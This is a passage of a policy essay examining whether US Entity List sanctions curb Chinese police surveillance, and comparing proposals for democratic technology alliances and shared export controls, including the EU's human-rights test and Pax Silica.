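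### Do the listings limit the police?

The listings can restrain Chinese police only if the companies need American inputs and cannot replace them, and if losing those inputs limits what the police can do.

The evidence that the companies need American inputs is fairly good. The falls in revenue and patents would be hard to explain if listed companies had not depended on American suppliers and partners. Albertson and colleagues also found that revenue fell fastest in electronics and computing.

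Whether they can replace those inputs depends on the company and the part. Albertson and colleagues cite Crosignani and colleagues (2025), who found that listed Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese and other foreign ones. Hikvision's growth is consistent with this finding. But revenue losses that are still growing after five years suggest that many smaller companies found no good substitutes. The most advanced chips are probably the hardest to replace, but many cameras and databases do not need them.

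The link between the companies' losses and the power of the police is the weakest part of the argument. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a second C4ADS report, examines almost 350,000 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It concludes that public security bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment and are acquiring AI-enabled biometric technology, and that Hikvision and its competitor Uniview, both under US sanctions, remain major manufacturers of what the state buys.

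*The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) describes how C4ADS flagged any contract that contained at least two of 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data". This produced 368 contracts in Xinjiang, of which only 55 named a public security bureau as the buyer. The police may be the largest single group of buyers there, but they account for far fewer than half of these contracts. Their true share could be higher, because the most sensitive contracts may never appear online.

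The suppliers matter more for export controls. Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology, a local company, had the most flagged contracts in Xinjiang, with 14, followed by the regional branch of China Mobile with ten. Police buy largely through distributors like these, and a listing that names only the manufacturer does not cover the distributors. Kondi argues for measures aimed at distributors and end users instead. The 2019 action did include end users, the 20 police bodies, but all of them were in Xinjiang.

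Competitors, including companies from other countries, can also fill the gap left by sanctioned companies. IPVM, an American publication that covers the surveillance industry, documented hundreds of Uniview projects across China in its *Uniview PRC China Investigation*, including Uyghur-tracking software for the government. Hikvision and Dahua were already under sanctions at the time, but the United States did not add Uniview to the Entity List until December 2024. A subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for supplying palm-print and fingerprint systems to the Hong Kong police, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026).

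Chinese police have also continued to upgrade their technology. Olcott (2026), in *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, drew on more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people familiar with the contracts to report that local governments across China were installing systems meant to track people, analyse their behaviour and predict unrest. So few documents cannot show how widespread or effective the systems are, but they make it difficult to argue that the listings have frozen police technology at its 2019 level.

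Supporters can reply that the police might have had better or cheaper systems without the listings. This is plausible, but no study has tested it. The evidence so far supports the claim that listing hurts many companies, but gives little reason to think it has reduced surveillance in China.

A separate argument for the listings is that a company supplying the police who run mass detentions takes part in what they do, even if the police could have bought the same server elsewhere. A government can reasonably forbid its own companies to take part, and the licence requirement does so for direct sales to the bodies it names. This argument holds despite Hikvision's growth. It is much harder to reconcile with the gaps in the restrictions, because an American company that sells to an unlisted subsidiary or a careless distributor may be just as complicit.

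### The charge that trade motives taint the listings

China has rejected the accusations about Xinjiang and treated the listings as interference. Critics elsewhere have suspected that the United States was using human rights as a pretext to hold back successful competitors. The 2019 listings added to this suspicion because they took effect the day before high-level trade talks opened in Washington, though the Commerce Department said the two were unrelated. The department's suspension of the Affiliates Rule is stronger evidence for the critics, because in that case the government gave up an export control in exchange for concessions on other matters.

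The usual reply is that the stated reasons for the 2019 listings are valid on their own. Twenty of the 28 bodies were police institutions, which don't compete with American businesses, and the evidence on Xinjiang from the United Nations human rights office and Human Rights Watch does not depend on Washington's motives. Trade interests have also delayed sanctions. In June 2020, Trump told the news site Axios that he had held off on sanctioning Chinese officials over Xinjiang because he was in the middle of a trade deal.

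Mixed motives can make the measure less effective, even though they do not make the accusations false. A listing puts pressure on a company or a police force only if a change in behaviour would get it removed. Millward and Peterson (2020) urged the United States to state more clearly what its measures on Xinjiang were for, including closing the camps, reducing surveillance and ending the profiling of people as future criminals. The 2019 rule sets no such conditions. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The unanimity requirement offers some protection against a quick political bargain, but it also means that a company that stopped working for the Xinjiang police would have no assurance of getting off the list.

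## Alliances of democracies and shared export controls

American blacklists did not stop a Thales subsidiary from supplying the Hong Kong police. Advocates of alliances want democracies to close such gaps by restricting the same exports. Most advocates also want democracies to agree on limits to their own use of the technology and to offer other countries better alternatives to buy.

### Three proposals

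The best-known proposal is for a "T-12" of "techno-democracies", meaning liberal democracies with advanced economies and strong technology sectors (Cohen and Fontaine 2020). Jared Cohen was then a Google executive, and Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They proposed the United States, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, South Korea, Finland, Sweden, India and Israel as members. The group would be informal, like the G-7, with no large secretariat or defence pact.

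The T-12 would begin by sharing information about supply chains, agreeing on rules for facial recognition and aligning export controls on cyber-surveillance tools. Later it could jointly control chipmaking equipment. It might also lend money to developing countries that want trusted equipment. Autocracies would lose access to some technology and face more competition for customers. Cohen and Fontaine point out that informal groups have succeeded before, citing the hardened cockpit doors that followed the G-8's work after the September 2001 attacks. A ban on surveillance exports would probably be harder to agree on than safer planes, which every government wants, because some companies would lose sales.

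Eileen Donahoe of Stanford University argues in *System Rivalry*, published by Just Security in September 2021, that China exports a whole model of government, in which equipment, loans, propaganda and technical standards reinforce one another. She therefore thinks democracies should not treat each repressive product as a separate problem. Donahoe does not name the members of her "democratic alliance". She asks democracies to assess the human-rights effects of their own systems, to return to the international bodies that set standards, and to invest in technology and export digital infrastructure through trade and aid. Her plan does not include export controls and would restrain autocracies mainly by making their model less attractive to everyone else.

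Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, is more concerned with future AI systems. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. Its members would secure their supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Its rivals would eventually be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same offer.

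In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggested that the coalition start with like-minded democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards. He did not list the members, but they would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it.

### What joint controls could stop

Supporters of joint controls argue that a single country's restrictions can be evaded, that democracies together hold supplies that autocracies need, and that common rules would close the gaps.

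The first claim is well supported, since blacklisted Chinese companies have found other suppliers. But a joint ban is not always much stronger than an American one. Suppose an American company offers a police force a camera system for $10 million and a European company offers an equally good one for $11 million. If no other supplier is cheaper, an American ban costs the police $1 million. If Europe joins the ban, the added cost depends on what the remaining suppliers charge. But if a Chinese company sells an equally good system for $9 million, the police can buy that one, and neither ban costs them anything.

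Democracies control key parts of the advanced chip supply chain. American, Dutch and Japanese companies dominate the market for chipmaking equipment, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan followed the United States in restricting exports of some of it. Democracies have less control over the supply of cameras and facial-recognition software. Cohen and Fontaine themselves wrote in 2020 that China had overtaken the United States in facial recognition. Joint controls are therefore strongest for the most advanced computing, which much of today's surveillance does not need. They could matter more as police adopt large AI models.

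Common rules are also hard to agree on in existing forums. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, works by consensus and includes Russia, which can therefore block new controls. That is a good reason to try a smaller group, although it would leave more suppliers outside.

### Who buys Chinese surveillance AI

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, counts 201 Chinese export deals involving facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy the technology from China. They were not more likely to buy AI from the United States or other frontier technologies from China, which makes it less likely that the pattern only reflects greater overall trade with China.

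These governments were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, and the purchases coincided with declines in the quality of their political institutions. The study does not establish that the equipment caused the decline, because a government already becoming more repressive might buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time.

How much an affordable alternative from democratic suppliers would help depends on why a government is buying. When the United States pressed other countries to exclude the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei from their 5G networks, many governments replied that nobody else sold a complete system as cheaply. A subsidised European or Korean network could meet that need. But if a government buys facial recognition because people are protesting, a democratic supplier that met its demand would replace the vendor without reducing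 the surveillance. An alternative could still help governments that want traffic cameras or a secure phone network and would accept legal limits on their use.

Democracies already give some help of this kind. The White House's *Advancing Technology for Democracy at Home and Abroad* (2023) describes American funding to strengthen Costa Rica's cybersecurity after ransomware attacks. But Costa Rica wanted protection from criminals, so the case offers little evidence about whether aid can persuade a government to forgo tools for watching its critics.

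### The contest over technical standards

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes technical standards that help equipment from different makers work together. Both governments and companies can propose standards. The standards are voluntary, but a government without its own experts may copy them into national rules or purchasing contracts. A company whose design becomes the standard has an advantage in winning those contracts.

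In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Donahoe warns that such work can build repressive features into future technology. A standard can do this by specifying what a system records about each person and how easily other agencies can search it. Still, a standard for video quality does not make a government track dissidents, and governments can track them without one.

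Democracies can compete in standards bodies without bans, by sending more engineers and drafting better proposals. They won a prominent contest in 2022, when member states of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to lead it over a Russian candidate. But the ITU's head does not write its standards, so the election matters less than who attends the technical meetings.

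### The EU's human-rights test for exports

The EU's AI Act leaves sales abroad to export law. For surveillance technology, that is mainly the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, which covers goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. An annex lists the items that need a licence to leave the Union, including some equipment for intercepting phone calls and for controlling spyware.

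Article 5 adds a human-rights test for cyber-surveillance items not on the list. An exporter needs a licence if the national authority tells it that the items are or may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns through its own checks that the buyer intends such a use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

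The test covers only items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. Spyware fits that description much better than cameras do. In guidelines from October 2024, the European Commission concluded that ordinary cameras filming public places do not meet the test. Facial recognition does not automatically qualify either, because it has many other uses. Software that analyses stored video may qualify if its makers specially designed it for covert surveillance.

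If a European company sells a foreign police force a program designed to search metro footage secretly for protesters, Article 5 could apply, provided that the authority or the company knows enough about the planned use. Article 5 probably does not apply if the police instead buy a general-purpose facial-recognition program, even if they use it in the same way. Article 9 lets a national government require a licence for other unlisted items on human-rights grounds, but does not oblige it to.

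National authorities also make the licensing decisions, so member states can apply the same law differently. In 2022, Greece's foreign ministry confirmed to *The New York Times* that in November 2021, two months after the new regulation took effect, it had licensed the export of Predator spyware to Madagascar. The Commission must evaluate the regulation between September 2026 and September 2028, which gives the Union an opportunity to reconsider the definition.

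### A voluntary code, and an American withdrawal

The United States and several partners launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in December 2021 at the first Summit for Democracy. It is the closest thing to the export coalition that Cohen and Fontaine wanted. BIS's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023) announced the initiative's code of conduct, which it described as "voluntary, nonbinding". The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Linked with Human Rights Concerns in New Initiative* lists 24 countries that had endorsed the code alongside the United States by April 2023. Nine of the T-12, including the United States, had endorsed it by then, but Sweden, India and Israel had not.

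DFAT's *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology* covers any dual-use technology going to users who could misuse it for serious human-rights abuses. This is broader than the EU's test and would include the general-purpose program in the metro example, but the obligations are much weaker. Governments promise to "make efforts" to keep their controls appropriate, to seek assurances from buyers, and to share information about risks. The code does not require them to refuse a licence, and one member can still approve a sale that another has rejected.

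The code of conduct may still have helped officials who already wanted to act. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023), the United States amended its rules at the same time to make protecting human rights worldwide an explicit ground for adding organisations to the Entity List. The subscribing states also promised to meet regularly, but there is no clear public evidence that they were still doing so in late 2026.

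American policy has changed since then. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 ordered withdrawal from dozens of international bodies, including the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet (Federal Register, 2026). The Freedom Online Coalition (2026) confirmed that the United States formally notified it on 10 February, and it continues without its most powerful member. The withdrawal removed a place where the United States had worked with other democracies on the rules that Donahoe wanted them to settle. It opened no new legal gap, because the coalition never controlled exports.

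Feldstein (2026), in *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape*, links such decisions to a wider shift toward using digital policy to pursue national interests. The Trump administration broke with the Biden administration's policy of promoting "digital solidarity" among countries that respect rights. But Feldstein finds that many other governments now also put national interests first in digital policy, whether or not they admit it.

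### Pax Silica admits non-democracies

The largest US-led technology grouping in late 2026 is Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories.

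The Pax Silica consortium does not require its members to be democracies. In June, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reported that members included Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, none of which holds free elections for its national leadership. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, described the group to The National (2026) as a "coalition of capabilities" and said that talks about admitting Saudi Arabia were at an early stage. The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with a commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security.

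A separate statement under the same initiative, signed by 35 countries, favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This position is in tension with the EU's outright bans on some AI uses.

Some of Pax Silica's work could make export controls harder to evade. On 15 November 2026, ten members, again including Qatar and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which addresses unauthorised transfers of technology. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a related American plan to compare cargo manifests with customs and shipping records, beginning in Panama. This might reveal that a shipment of servers went to an unexpected buyer. The State Department offered up to $50 million for the project, but the public listing showed estimated funding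 of $0. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received an award.

Pax Silica resembles the supply-chain half of Amodei's entente, but without the condition on repression. The Gulf states have money and energy for data centres, which are sound commercial reasons to include them. But an alliance that needs them is badly placed to press anyone over surveillance. In October 2022, Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan voted with China when the UN Human Rights Council decided, by 19 votes to 17, not to debate the UN human rights office's report on Xinjiang.

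### Objections to the alliances

Critics find it hypocritical for democracies to organise against tools that they sell and use themselves. American companies helped build China's surveillance system, and the 128 American deals in the trade study are a substantial share of the market. In *Out of Control* (2020), Amnesty International reported that a French company now called Idemia had won a contract to supply facial recognition to Shanghai's public security bureau. NSO Group, based in Israel, a proposed T-12 member, told a European Parliament inquiry that it had sold its Pegasus spyware in 14 EU countries.

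Donahoe accepts much of this criticism and therefore puts restraint at home first. Cohen and Fontaine reply that a group of democracies would give members a place to challenge one another, and mention NSO as an example. The United States showed that such pressure is possible when it added NSO to the Entity List in 2021, but it acted alone. Neither the T-12 plan nor the 2023 code includes a way to suspend a member that keeps selling. Amodei's entry condition comes closer to solving this problem, if members would enforce it against a country whose chips or money they needed.

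Other critics fear that blocs will drive undecided countries away. Webster and Sherman, in *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism* (2021), argue that "clubs of techno-democracies" ignore how interconnected people and technologies remain. A country that buys Chinese cameras, American software and European phone networks has little to gain from choosing a side. Advocates answer that the groups they propose would grow. Cohen and Fontaine wanted about 20 members within five years and suggested Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, while Amodei proposes attracting countries by sharing the benefits of AI. These offers are more persuasive if new members help write the rules, but the T-12 would have begun drafting them before new members joined.

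The physicist Max Tegmark raises a different objection in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that the entente strategy harms American security too. Nobody yet knows how to control artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work, so whoever wins a race to build it could lose control of it. Amodei's 2026 plan includes joint work on this danger, but only among coalition members, and the fastest rival would probably be outside the coalition. The objection applies less to the T-12's spyware controls, which do not depend on winning that race.

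Commercial interests may be the hardest obstacle. Canada and South Korea were considering Huawei's equipment even while the United States was pressing its allies over the company. Advocates can reply that joint controls make restraint cheaper, because an exporter that gives up a sale does not lose it to an ally's company. That works only if each government trusts the others to keep to the agreement, and the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule makes such trust harder. Amodei's company also competes with the Chinese developers that chip controls would slow down. This gives governments a reason to judge the argument for controls on evidence from people with less at stake, though it does not make the argument wrong.
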